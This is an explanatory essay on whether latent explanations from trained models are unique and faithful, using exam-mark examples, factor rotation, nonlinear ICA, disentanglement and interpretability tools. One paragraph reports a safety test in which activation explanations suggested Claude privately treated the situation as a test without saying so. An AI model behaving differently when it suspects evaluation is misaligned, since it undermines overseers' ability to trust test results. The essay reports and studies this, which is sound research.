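# Are the latent explanations of trained models unique, and are they faithful to the data?

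## What a latent explanation is

A latent variable is one that a model uses to account for data but that nobody observes. Intelligence is a familiar example. Psychologists can't measure it directly, so they infer it from the pattern of a person's results across many tests. A latent explanation consists of one or more latent variables, with their values, offered as the reason for some data or a prediction. For example, "Her marks are high because her mathematical ability is high" is a latent explanation. Trained machine-learning models now supply such explanations of cells, genomes and their own inner workings. Even if such an explanation fits the data perfectly, many others may fit just as well, and it may be false.

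### Two exam marks and two unseen abilities

Suppose a school records two marks for each student, one in physics and one in history. The marks are the observations, meaning the measured values. To explain them, a teacher supposes that each student has a mathematical ability and a verbal ability, that both abilities can affect both marks, and that each mark also contains some luck. Nobody has measured the abilities, so the teacher has to infer them from the marks.

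Written out with probabilities, the teacher's account is a generative model: a description of how the data came about, complete enough that one could simulate new students from it. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, compare this kind of modelling to the work of a meteorologist who writes down the physics behind the weather. The model needs a prior, $p(z)$, which gives the probability of each combination of abilities $z$ before anyone has looked at a mark. It also needs a rule, $p(x \mid z)$, for how probable the marks $x$ are for a student with those abilities. Since any combination of abilities might lie behind a given pair of marks, the probability of the marks adds up the contributions of all of them:

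$$p(x) = \sum_z p(z)\, p(x \mid z)$$

*An Introduction to Discrete Variational Autoencoders* (Jeffares and Liu, 2025) derives this form from the law of total probability. When abilities are continuous, an integral replaces the sum.

For example, suppose each ability is either high or low and all four combinations are equally common, so each has a prior probability of 0.25. A student with both abilities high has a 0.8 chance of strong marks in both exams, a student with only one ability high has a 0.1 chance, and a student with neither has no chance. The probability of two strong marks is then 0.2 + 0.025 + 0.025 + 0 = 0.25. Bayes' rule divides each contribution by this total, so if a student gets two strong marks, the probability that both her abilities are high rises from 0.25 to 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8. This updated probability, $p(z \mid x)$, is the posterior. The teacher's explanation is based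 on it: she did well in both exams, probably because she is good at both. The school's records can be used to check only the total, $p(x)$, not the individual terms of the sum.

A predictor takes some observations and returns a guess about another, such as the history mark from the physics mark, and it need not mention abilities at all. Many neural networks are predictors, including the large language models that predict the next piece of a text. Between input and output, such a network computes long lists of numbers, and the list at one layer and one position in the input is called an activation. Engineers can read every number in an activation, so activations aren't hidden in the way that abilities are. But reading the numbers doesn't show what they stand for, if they stand for anything, and latent variables could help explain that.

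### Factors, features and sentences

Latent explanations in machine learning come in three main kinds. The oldest consists of factors in a generative model, such as the two abilities. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) gives an example from biology, in which the observations are the activity levels of many genes in a cell and the factors are a much smaller number of biological processes. An unknown mixing function turns the factors into gene activity, so that switching on one process changes the activity of all the genes that belong to it. Moran and Aragam distinguish two aims for such a model, generation and understanding. A model used for generation only has to produce realistic data, while one used for understanding has to have the right factors. There has been far more progress on generation, but a model that generates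 realistic data may still have the wrong factors, because models with quite different factors and mixing functions can produce exactly the same distribution of data.

Features are latent variables that a researcher finds in the activations of a network that has already learned to predict. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a feature, active on some inputs and inactive on the rest. Evo 2, a language model trained on DNA sequences, has a feature numbered f/19746 that its developers linked to prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA in the genomes of bacteria. When *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, used this feature as a detector, it activated clearly over the prophages in some genomes. In others it gave a noisy signal or activated in unrelated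 regions, so "prophage" describes the feature only roughly. Features don't come with labels. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts protein structures, a language model proposes a biological label for a feature, and the researchers then derive a falsifiable prediction from the label.

Finally, a model can write its hypothesis in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system in which one copy of a language model turns an activation into a passage of text and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, the text for its activations gave "rabbit" as the planned rhyme before the model reached the end of the line. The latent variable here is the planned rhyme, and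 its value is "rabbit". Sentences are much easier to read than a column of factor values, but the system sometimes invents details. In one case it reported phrases such as "Wearing my white jacket" although the context contained nothing similar. The proposed "Scientist AI" would state hypotheses in words about the world in general, not only about activations.

### Unique, true of the data, true of the model

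We can ask whether a latent explanation of any kind is unique, faithful to the data, and faithful to the model. It is unique if no other latent variables would account for the same evidence equally well. It is faithful to the data if it is true of the process that produced the data. It is faithful to the model if the output of the model that gave it depended on what the explanation names.

The distinction between the two sorts of faithfulness goes back at least to Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, who studied explanations in terms of observed inputs. They trained a simple model to predict whether people would die within five years from their age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. The model never received body mass index. One standard way of dividing the credit for a prediction among the inputs gave body mass index nothing, as one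 would expect. Another, which follows the correlations in the data, gave it a share. Chen and colleagues argue that neither method is wrong, because people want different things from an explanation. Someone whom a bank has refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model responded to, since changing anything else won't change the decision. A biologist looking for the genes that make a leukaemia respond to a drug has little interest in which of several correlated genes one particular model happened to pick. She wants the genes that matter in the disease. (Even faithfulness to the model has no agreed test: *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the published criteria share an idea which they leave incompletely specified.)

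The exam example shows that the three answers can differ widely. Suppose first that the teacher is right and the marks do come from mathematical and verbal ability. A colleague proposes that students differ in their general ability and in their leaning towards numbers or words. Each pair of mathematical and verbal abilities corresponds to a general level and a leaning. If the two abilities are independent and follow the same bell curve, the colleague's model can give every pair of marks the same probability as the teacher's, so further marks of the same kind will never favour either model. The teacher's explanation is therefore true of the students but not unique.

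The two accounts differ in substance, not just in wording, if their variables are supposed to be causes. Extra lessons that affect only mathematical ability would change one variable in the teacher's model, but would have to change both the level and the leaning in the colleague's. The marks on file don't cover any such lessons, so they can't settle which account is right.

The teacher could make her explanation unique by adding assumptions. Suppose she assumes that verbal ability has no effect on the physics mark, and also fixes how much of each mark is due to luck. These assumptions rule out her colleague's version, and everyone who analyses the marks under them will find the same two abilities. But physics exams contain long questions in prose. If verbal ability helps students answer those, her explanation is unique under her assumptions but wrong about the students.

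Suppose the school buys a program that predicts a student's history mark from their physics mark and prints a reason beside each prediction. The program only multiplies the physics mark by one constant and adds another, while a separate routine prints "strong verbal ability". The printed reason may be true of a given student, but it doesn't explain the program's prediction, because no step of the calculation involved verbal ability. A different program might compute an internal score for general ability and base every prediction on it. The reason "high general ability" would then correctly describe how the program made its prediction, even if students had no such general ability.

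An explanation that is true of the model may still not be the only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a tiny network in which two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on whenever at least one of them is on. If either node is switched off, the other still reproduces the output for every input. An analyst using this test will find "the output runs through A" and "the output runs through B" equally good, and preferring the smaller explanation doesn't help because they are the same size. The analyst has to intervene on the individual nodes to identify the explanation that includes both.

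### Why it matters in practice

Scientists often train models on data from nature hoping to learn from what the models find, but good predictions are weak evidence that a model has found anything they can learn from. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them accurately, even for solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of gravitational forces. The forces it then predicted implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and the law differed between subsets of the data. Training choices also matter. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), networks given many past positions learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did, while Newtonian forces appeared inside the network only when the researchers limited its input to two positions. In a less extreme case from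 biology, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) matched between 29 and 59 percent of the features in two single-cell models to entries in databases of known biology, but found little in them about which genes control which, so a biologist who treated those features as causes would be designing experiments around correlations.

When a model's output is used to decide something about a person, the stated reason can do harm that the prediction alone would not. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a hiring system that accurately predicts how long employees stay. An employer who reads a low forecast as a lack of diligence has added a latent variable that the forecast's accuracy doesn't support, since people also leave because of working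 conditions or better offers. In the paper's other case, which is close to the teacher's, a low test score may predict low university marks quite well. But for a student from a poorly funded school, the score may partly reflect fewer chances to prepare. A university that reads it as a limited capacity to learn will reject her for a false reason.

The same caution applies to explanations of how a model sees its own situation. Anthropic ran a safety test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code. In 16 percent of cases, text explanations of Claude's activations showed signs that it was treating the situation as a test, although it never said so in its answers. This makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, but only if the explanations are accurate. Anthropic reads such texts for recurring themes rather than single claims, and looks for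 independent confirmation before fully trusting them.

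## Why a perfect fit does not single out the latent variables

The teacher and her colleague attributed the same marks to different abilities, and more marks of the same kind could not have shown who was right. The problem is general, and the argument for this has three premises.

Premise 1: Data count for or against a model only through the probabilities that the model gives to observations.

Premise 2: Unless extra assumptions rule them out, there are always other models with different latent variables that give each possible observation the same probability as the trained model does.

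Premise 3: Some of those models imply different answers to questions the explanation was meant to settle, such as what would happen if someone changed the system.

Conclusion: A perfect fit, even to unlimited data, doesn't show which latent variables are right.

Two models are observationally equivalent if they give every possible observation the same probability. A reparametrization is a change of latent variables that leaves all predictions about observations the same. Most of the mathematics concerns Premise 2, which is trivially true if the rival models can take any form and becomes more surprising as their form is restricted.

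### Any latent variable can fit

Suppose a school knows the exact distribution $p(o)$ of its observations $o$. Take any unobserved variable $z$, and make up a rule $q(z \mid o)$ that gives the probability of each value of $z$ for each observation. Mukundan and colleagues multiply the two to get a joint model:

$$p_q(o, z) = p(o)\, q(z \mid o)$$

For each observation, the probabilities in $q$ add up to 1, so summing over $z$ gives back $p(o)$, and the fit is perfect for any choice of $q$.

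In the earlier example, a quarter of the students got strong marks in both exams. Let $z$ be whether a student has a private tutor, which the school never recorded. One analyst supposes that 90 percent of the students with two strong marks have a tutor, as do 20 percent of the others. By Bayes' rule, 37.5 percent of all students then have a tutor, and the chance of two strong marks is 0.6 with a tutor and 0.04 without. A second analyst supposes that the shares are 20 and 60 percent. Half of all students then have a tutor, and the chance of two strong marks is 0.1 with a tutor and 0.4 without. Both models give the correct total of 0.25, but tutoring appears to help greatly in the first and to hurt in the second. Collecting more marks wouldn't show which model is right, because both give the same probabilities for the marks.

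The problem remains in serious models, which are more restricted and don't let analysts simply invent their figures, as these two did. Even if the teacher makes the strong assumptions that there are exactly two abilities, that they are independent, that each follows the same bell curve, and that each mark is a weighted sum of the two, the abilities are still not uniquely determined.

### Rotating the abilities

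Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be a student's physics and history marks, counted as points above or below the average. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be her mathematical and verbal abilities, which are independent and standard normal (a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1). Luck would add the same amount to every model below, so we can leave it out. The teacher's model is

$$x_1 = 3z_1 + z_2, \qquad x_2 = z_1 + 3z_2$$

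Statisticians call the weights loadings. Each mark has a variance of 3² + 1² = 10, and the covariance of the two marks, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is 3·1 + 1·3 = 6. In matrix form:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AA^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 6 \\ 6 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

When marks are normally distributed, their averages, variances and covariance determine the whole distribution. Any other loadings that give the same matrix on the right are therefore observationally equivalent to the teacher's.

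To find some, imagine plotting every student as a point, with mathematical ability across the page and verbal ability up it. The points form a round cloud, dense in the middle, that looks the same from every direction. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, each student gets two new coordinates, $w_1 = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $w_2 = (z_2 - z_1)/\sqrt{2}$. Because the cloud is round, these are also independent and standard normal. In terms of them, the marks are

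$$x_1 = 2.83\,w_1 - 1.41\,w_2, \qquad x_2 = 2.83\,w_1 + 1.41\,w_2$$

In the colleague's model, the variances are 8 + 2 = 10 and the covariance is 8 − 2 = 6, as before. A higher $w_1$ raises both marks equally, so $w_1$ can be interpreted as general ability. A higher $w_2$ raises the history mark and lowers the physics mark, so $w_2$ can be interpreted as a contrast between words and numbers.

A student scores 3 points above average in physics and 1 point above average in history. In the teacher's model, her mathematical ability is 1 and her verbal ability is 0, so she is good at mathematics and average with words. In the colleague's model, her general ability is 0.71 and her contrast is −0.71, so she is fairly able overall and better with numbers than with words. The models differ on what extra mathematics lessons would change, so Premise 3 holds here too.

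Any other angle would have fit the data as well as 45 degrees. The two variances and one covariance give only three equations for the four loadings, so the angle remains free. With ten exams and ten abilities, there would be 100 loadings and only 55 distinct variances and covariances. In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) trace this problem to classical factor analysis, the statistical method behind many theories of intelligence. They note that popular deep generative models share the problem because they also tend to assume normally distributed latent variables.

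### A construction for curved mixing functions

The ambiguity arises partly because the abilities follow a bell curve. If they followed some other distribution, the cloud wouldn't be round, and turning the axes would detectably change the marks. When the marks are weighted sums of the abilities, that is enough to recover the original abilities, apart from their order and scale. But genes and pixels rarely depend on their causes through weighted sums, and once the mixing function may be curved, the ambiguity returns whatever the distribution.

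Darmois showed this in 1952, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen gave a slightly more general version in 1999. Their construction produces independent latent variables from any data. For the exam marks, it works as follows.

1. Replace each physics mark by its percentile, the share of students who scored lower. Call this $y_1$. It is spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the marks looked like.
2. Replace each history mark by its percentile among only those students who have the same physics mark. Call this $y_2$. It is spread evenly between 0 and 1 among students with a low physics mark, and just as evenly among students with a high one. Knowing $y_1$ therefore gives no information about $y_2$, which makes the two independent.
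3. If there are more exams, rank each further mark among the students who match on all the earlier ones.
4. Run the procedure backwards. $y_1$ gives the physics mark, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ together give the history mark. This reverse procedure is a mixing function, so anyone who draws two independent random numbers and feeds them through it will produce marks with exactly the right distribution.

With the marks above, the formulas are short. Physics marks have a variance of 10. Among students with a physics mark of $x_1$, history marks average $0.6x_1$ and have a variance of 10 − 6²/10 = 6.4. Writing $\Phi$ for the function that turns a standard normal score into a percentile,

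$$y_1 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x_1}{\sqrt{10}}\right), \qquad y_2 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x_2 - 0.6x_1}{\sqrt{6.4}}\right)$$

The student with marks of 3 and 1 has $y_1 = 0.83$ and $y_2 = 0.38$. These two latent variables are independent and reproduce the marks perfectly, but the first is only her physics mark in different units. The search for independent latent variables behind a curved mixing function is usually called *nonlinear ICA*. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this outcome "the absurd case", in which any measured quantity can pass for one of the hidden causes. If we had started with history, the first latent variable would have been her history mark in different units.

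If the marks are normally distributed and we convert the two percentiles into standard normal scores, the construction gives the teacher's model rotated by about 18 degrees, with loadings of 3.16 and 0 for physics and 1.90 and 2.53 for history. She would get the same model by assuming that verbal ability has no effect on the physics mark. Because the model leaves out luck, that assumption makes "mathematical ability" the physics mark on a different scale.

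The construction has many other outcomes, because one can begin with any function of the two marks, such as their average, and rank the rest against that. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that one can also stretch the resulting percentiles into whatever distributions the true abilities have, so knowing those distributions in advance doesn't help identify the abilities. Schell and Oberhauser (2021) write that, in general, the data allow infinitely many explanations that "are not otherwise meaningfully related to the true explanation".

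### Twelve thousand models

In the 2010s many researchers hoped that neural networks would find the real factors behind images without labels. They wanted disentangled representations, in which changing one factor, such as an object's position, changes only one learned variable. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can guarantee such a representation without labels for arbitrary generative models.

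Their theorem covers any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density. It states that infinitely many transformations turn them into new variables with exactly the same joint distribution, while each new variable depends on every old one. The proof converts each latent variable to a percentile and then to a standard normal score, rotates the scores, and reverses the two conversions. Suppose that two independent abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that the students fill a square. Rotating the abilities directly would tilt the square, but rotating their normal scores does not. A student at 0.84 and 0.50 has normal scores of 1 and 0, which a 45-degree rotation changes to 0.71 and −0.71. Converting these back to percentiles gives 0.76 and 0.24. When we do this for every student, the new variables fill the same square just as evenly.

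Suppose a method has found the first pair of variables. If the second pair had produced the images instead, the images would be exactly the same, so the method would still return the first pair and be wrong. Locatello and colleagues concluded that a method needs built-in preferences, and that these have to match the way the data arose. They didn't conclude that the task is hopeless in practice, since real images may have structure that a well-designed method can exploit.

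They then tested whether the leading methods had such preferences. All six were variational autoencoders, generative models trained together with a network that estimates the latent variables behind each observation. The team trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images whose true factors were known. They tried six strengths of each method's preference for disentanglement and repeated each run with 50 random seeds, which set a network's starting point. On average, the choice of method explained 37 percent of the variation in how well the models disentangled the factors. Method and strength together explained 59 percent, and the seed accounted for the rest. In many cases, a model with poor settings and a good seed did better than one with good settings and a bad seed.

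Someone without labels could not have reliably identified the lucky runs. Measures that need no labels, such as how accurately a model rebuilt its images, showed no clear relation to disentanglement. Settings chosen on one data set were of little use on another. When both the data and the scoring measure changed, they did at least as well as a random choice only 54.9 percent of the time, barely better than chance. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the paper, adds that different measures don't always agree on what counts as disentangled, so the scores themselves are open to question. The experiment covered one network design and a fixed range of settings, so it can't rule out that better settings existed. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because researchers have since turned to extra information that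 makes the latent variables recoverable.

### Does simplicity break the tie?

Few people would take seriously a theory that students' marks come from a physics percentile and a leftover. Scientists prefer simple explanations, and one might hope that this preference picks out the right model among those that fit the data.

The first difficulty is that there are many reasonable kinds of simplicity, and they can favor different models. In the exam example, someone who wants as many zero loadings as possible will choose the model with loadings of 3.16 and 0 for physics, or its mirror image with the zero under history. Someone who wants a single variable to account for as much variance as possible will choose the colleague's model, in which general ability accounts for 16 of the 20 points. Someone who wants the same pattern for both exams and no negative loadings will choose the teacher's model.

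Suppose, though, that everyone agrees on one. For two models $M_1$ and $M_2$ and data $D$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p(M_1 \mid D)}{p(M_2 \mid D)} = \frac{p(D \mid M_1)}{p(D \mid M_2)} \times \frac{p(M_1)}{p(M_2)}$$

If the models are observationally equivalent, the first fraction on the right is exactly 1 for any data. Someone who thinks the teacher's model is three times as probable as the colleague's before seeing any marks will still think so after seeing the marks of ten million students. That preference comes from the prior, not the data. Mukundan and colleagues similarly say that a regulariser, a penalty on complexity that engineers add during training, may select a model that the observations have not identified.

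Data sometimes count against complexity. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible results, so a more rigid model can give a higher probability to the result that occurs. But this cannot help us choose between observationally equivalent models, because they give the same probability to every possible set of data.

Choosing between equivalent models differs from ordinary inference, even though both need a prior. Ordinarily, evidence reduces the prior's influence. If a rival model gave each student's marks a probability 10 percent higher than the teacher's model does, a dozen students would be enough to cancel the threefold advantage. Between equivalent models, the prior keeps its full influence, so no amount of evidence can correct a mistaken one.

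Relying on simplicity is harmless when every model that fits would lead to the same decision. In an example from Mukundan and colleagues, the number of recorded cases in an epidemic depends on both how many people are infected and what share of infections doctors detect. A thousand cases could mean 10,000 infections with 10 percent detected, or 2,000 with 50 percent detected. A laboratory that only has to process the tests can use whichever model is simpler. But a government that wants to know how many people have had the disease needs other evidence of the detection rate, such as a survey that tests people at random.

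Simplicity is also a sensible guide to which hypothesis to test first. In *Position*, McCormick (2026) treats it as an assumption like any other. Anyone who relies on it should state which kind of simplicity they mean, which alternatives would remain without it, and what evidence would show the choice was wrong. One of his examples is the old theory that bad air causes disease. Foul smells did predict outbreaks, and the sanitary reforms that the theory inspired often improved health, because sewage also carries germs. The choice between the bad-air and germ theories therefore made little difference to whether a city should be cleaned up. But to find out how cholera spreads, researchers needed evidence that separated the effects of smells from those of germs, such as comparisons between water sources and, later, laboratory cultures.

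### Mechanisms proposed by language models

McCormick is mainly concerned with scientists who ask large language models to find the mechanism behind a set of observations. These observations are usually proxies, which reflect the underlying drivers only indirectly. Even in an easy case, where each group of measurements depends on a single driver, replacing the driver with its logarithm and adjusting the measurement rule to compensate leaves the data unchanged. But an intervention that adds a fixed amount to the driver in one version won't add a fixed amount in the other. McCormick fears what he calls narrative collapse, in which a language model picks one of the many compatible mechanisms and presents it as a fluent, settled story.

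He also proves a limit on how reliable a single answer can be. Suppose two mechanisms fit equally well but answer a question differently, as with the tutors who help and those who harm. The data look the same in either case, so a system that answers "tutoring helps" 70 percent of the time when that is true will also give that answer 70 percent of the time when it is false. Whatever the percentage, the system will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases, and a larger sample can't change that.

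This is a bound on the worst case, which scientists seldom face. If background knowledge makes one mechanism far more probable, naming that one will usually be right. A language model may have such knowledge, since its training text describes experiments that the data set doesn't include. McCormick considers a similar objection, that larger models and better data will find the true mechanism. He replies that new evidence of the right kind does help, but that the system should then state what it is relying on.

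His demonstration uses Gregor Mendel's peas. When Mendel crossed hybrid plants with each other, their offspring were round and yellow, round and green, wrinkled and yellow, or wrinkled and green in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1. Mendel explained this by hidden hereditary factors that the parents pass on. But two weighted coins, one for shape and one for colour, each with a 3/4 chance of the more common trait, give the same ratio without any inheritance. Crossing a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant separates the two explanations, because Mendel's predicts equal numbers of all four kinds, while the coins still give 9:3:3:1.

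McCormick then trained 60 small neural networks, identical except for their random seeds, on only the first kind of cross and tested them on the second. The networks that best predicted offspring held back from training gave round yellow offspring an average probability of nearly a half, when the correct figure is a quarter. Their predictions also differed from one another, with an average spread of 0.095, where 0 means identical predictions. The spread fell to 0.029 among the best networks trained on data from several labelled crosses. This supports his view that the right new data matter more than a larger amount of the old. It is weaker evidence about equivalent mechanisms, because the first networks were tested on a pair of parents absent from their training data, while the later networks were trained on examples of that same cross. The simulation also does not involve language models,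 and McCormick gives no figure for how often they produce a single unsupported explanation. He regards that as an open empirical question whose answer will vary with the model and the prompt.

Some critics may find his standard too strict, since much useful science rules out some explanations without settling on one. He accepts this, and applies the standard only to claims to have discovered a mechanism that would hold under intervention. Others may see narrative collapse as a flaw in how systems present their answers, which a better interface could fix. He partly agrees, but thinks the system would have to list the possible causes and also show which of them are incompatible, what each one assumes, and which test would distinguish them. He also grants that two mechanisms are equivalent for a given purpose if they answer the question at hand in the same way. But he worries that a language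 model's story tends to contain many further claims that nobody asked about, and that these can differ from one compatible mechanism to the next.

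## What it means for latent variables to be identifiable

A statement about latent variables is identifiable if it holds in every model that fits, given unlimited data and some stated assumptions. The teacher and her colleague gave different abilities to the student with marks of 3 and 1: (1, 0) in one model and (0.71, −0.71) in the other. But if we plot each pair as a point, both points are exactly 1 away from the average student, and this distance is the same for every other angle of the axes. So we can tell from the marks how unusual she is overall, but not how much of this is due to mathematics.

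In statistics, a model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions of the data. A coin's chance of heads is identifiable, because we can learn it from enough tosses. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that this definition covers only parameters, and that it isn't clear how to extend it to latent variables, which take new values for every student. Someone who knew the loadings exactly could work out each student's abilities by solving two equations if marks contained no luck, but if marks do contain luck, they could get only a posterior distribution over those abilities.

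The usual way round this is to compare the recovered latent variables with the true ones. Write $z$ for the true variables and $\hat z$ for the recovered ones. The latent variables are identifiable up to a class $\mathcal H$ of transformations if every model that fits, and that meets the assumptions, gives

$$\hat z = h(z) \quad \text{for some } h \text{ in } \mathcal H$$

Moran and Aragam explain how to find this class. If we transform the latent variables and undo the transformation in the mixing function, the data stay the same. The transformation belongs to the class if the assumptions still allow both the new latent variables and the new mixing function. In the exam example, the assumptions allow weighted sums of independent, standard normal abilities. Rotations and reflections belong to the class, but stretching an ability doesn't, because its variance would no longer be 1. If we also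 assume that verbal ability can't affect the physics mark and that each ability raises the mark it is named after, the class contains only the transformation that changes nothing.

### Three classes of transformation

Three classes come up again and again. The table shows what each could do to the abilities of three students.

| Student | True abilities (mathematical, verbal) | Reordered and rescaled | Mixed by a linear map | Changed separately |
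|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 3 | 30, −1 | 4, −2 | 1, 8 |
| Ben | 2, 1 | 10, −2 | 3, 1 | 8, 2 |
| Cara | 3, 2 | 20, −3 | 5, 1 | 27, 4 |

In the reordered version, the first variable is ten times verbal ability and the second is mathematical ability with its sign reversed. An interpreter who knows that the variables are correct up to order and scale can conclude that each one measures a single ability. She can also compare gaps between students on the same variable. Ana's lead over Ben in verbal ability is twice Cara's, and the same is true in the recovered numbers. But she can't tell which end of a variable means high ability without looking at some students. She also can't say that Ana is stronger verbally than mathematically, because the two variables have unrelated units.

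The linear version consists of the sum and the difference of the two abilities. Anyone who knew the map could reverse it, so no information is lost, but neither variable corresponds to a single ability. Ben and Cara have the same value for the second variable, although they differ in both abilities. Rules based on weighted sums can still be applied if the weights are changed. Suppose a college admits students when twice their mathematical ability plus their verbal ability exceeds 6. It can apply the same rule to the recovered variables by weighting the sum by 1.5 and the difference by 0.5. Ana and Ben score 5 either way, and Cara scores 8. An interpreter may therefore conclude that a weighted sum separates two groups of students, but not that a particular variable is "mathematics".

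In the last column, the first variable is the cube of mathematical ability, and the second is 2 raised to the power of verbal ability. Each variable again depends on one ability and ranks the students correctly (a decreasing function would have reversed the ranking). But the gaps between the values are not meaningful. Ben is halfway between Ana and Cara in mathematics, but the recovered values put him much closer to Ana. If extra lessons added the same amount to everybody's ability, an analyst using these values would wrongly conclude that the lessons help strong students most. Moran and Aragam define a disentangled representation as one that is correct except that the variables may be reordered and each may be transformed separately in this way. Earlier researchers often defined it as one whose variables are independent, but Darmois's construction shows that this definition is too weak.

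How fully latent variables need to be identified depends on what they are used for. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) matches classes of identifiability to tasks that involve the internals of language models. Variables that are right up to a linear map are enough for sorting inputs into two groups. Steering, which means pushing a model's activations in some direction to change its behaviour, requires the target concept's variables to be separate from those of other concepts, though the target's variables may be mixed with each other. Editing one item of a model's knowledge requires each variable to be identified individually. This matching is a proposal, and Joshi and colleagues list the weakest class that suffices for reliable steering as one of the questions that experiments still have to answer.

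### Agreement between runs and agreement with the world

A researcher who trains a network twice can check whether the two runs found the same latent variables, but usually not whether either run found the right ones. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) define agreement between runs and correctness separately.

Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the latent variables that a network with parameters $\theta$ computes from an observation $x$. Consider all the parameter settings that reach the lowest possible average training error on unlimited data. The latent variables are *statistically identifiable* up to $\mathcal H$, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, if for any two such settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$ there is an $h$ in $\mathcal H$ with

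$$\lVert f_\theta - h \circ f_{\theta'} \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The double bars stand for the largest distance between the two sets of latent variables over all observations, leaving out observations that have probability zero. For *structural identifiability*, the comparison is with the truth. Let $u(x)$ be the values of the true latent variables that make $x$ most probable. Every one of the best settings must then satisfy

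$$\lVert h \circ f_\theta - u \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

for some $h$ in $\mathcal H$. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, identifiability is exact, and otherwise it is near.

For example, suppose one run gives a student abilities of (1, 0) and another gives her (0.02, −0.98). Swapping the second run's variables and reversing the sign of one gives (0.98, 0.02), which is about 0.03 from the first run's values. If the same swap and reversal bring every student's values within 0.03 of the first run's, the two runs nearly agree up to order and sign. A tolerance of 0.03 is small if abilities vary by about 1 from student to student, but useless if they vary by 0.05. The definition is also strict, since two runs fail to meet it if even one student has a large gap.

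Allowing a tolerance makes the theory apply to many more models. Nelson and colleagues use this tolerance to prove that the inner layers of several common kinds of network nearly agree up to rotations, reflections and shifts. Both definitions still assume perfect training on unlimited data, conditions that no real training run meets.

Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. If two runs both match the truth up to a rotation, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, they match each other up to a rotation with an error of at most $2\varepsilon$. Statistical identifiability doesn't imply structural identifiability, because all the runs can share a false assumption. If the teacher's model is right but a program sets the effect of verbal ability on physics to zero, every run on unlimited data gives the student with marks of 3 and 1 abilities of (0.95, −0.32) instead of (1,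 0). This answer is still correct up to rotation, since rotating it by 18 degrees gives her true abilities. A claim to have recovered the truth is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the class of transformations up to which the truth was recovered.

Nelson and colleagues give a still simpler example, in which analysts fit a straight line to a curved relationship. Suppose that $x$ hours of revision add $10x - x^2$ marks, so that revision helps for the first five hours and then does harm, and that students' hours are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Everyone who fits a line to enough data will get a slope of zero and may conclude that revision makes no difference, although five hours of it add 25 marks. Unlimited data determine the straight line closest to the true curve, but that line depends on who was in the sample as well as on the effects of revision. If students' hours had been spread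 evenly between 0 and 5, the slope would have been 5.

Writers use the term "identifiability" in different ways. The structural notion comes from econometrics. Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether only one structure in a model could have generated a given distribution, and assumed that the model contained the true structure. Moran and Aragam use "statistical identifiability" for recovering the latent factors themselves, and contrast it with "causal identifiability", which concerns the causal relations between those factors.

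### Well defined but not meaningful

Even variables that come out the same in every run may mean nothing to a reader. The standard example is principal component analysis, a common way to summarise data. Its first component is the direction in which the data vary most, its second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. For the exam marks, the components are the sum and the difference of the two marks, each divided by √2, with variances of 16 and 4.

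Anyone who analyses the same marks will get the same components, apart from their arbitrary signs, as *Principal Component Analysis* (2018) explains. However, if two components have equal variances, any rotation of the pair is equally good. When the variances are close but not equal, a little noise can change the components greatly, a problem that *Rotated spectral principal component analysis (rsPCA) for identifying dynamical modes of variability* (2020) raises for climate data.

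The components can be well defined and still be uninformative. *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (2023) applied the method to an image generator. For each of four concepts, the researchers removed the top five components one at a time and generated the images again. Most of the components were hard to interpret, and removing them didn't change the meaning consistently across images. Components can also be misleading. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes "phantom oscillations", wave-shaped components that can appear even when the data don't oscillate, for instance because of noise or because the data change smoothly over time. *Estimating the construct validity of Principal Components Analysis* (2024) found that whether components capture the latent variables behind the data depends on subtle assumptions about those variables, some of them counterintuitive.

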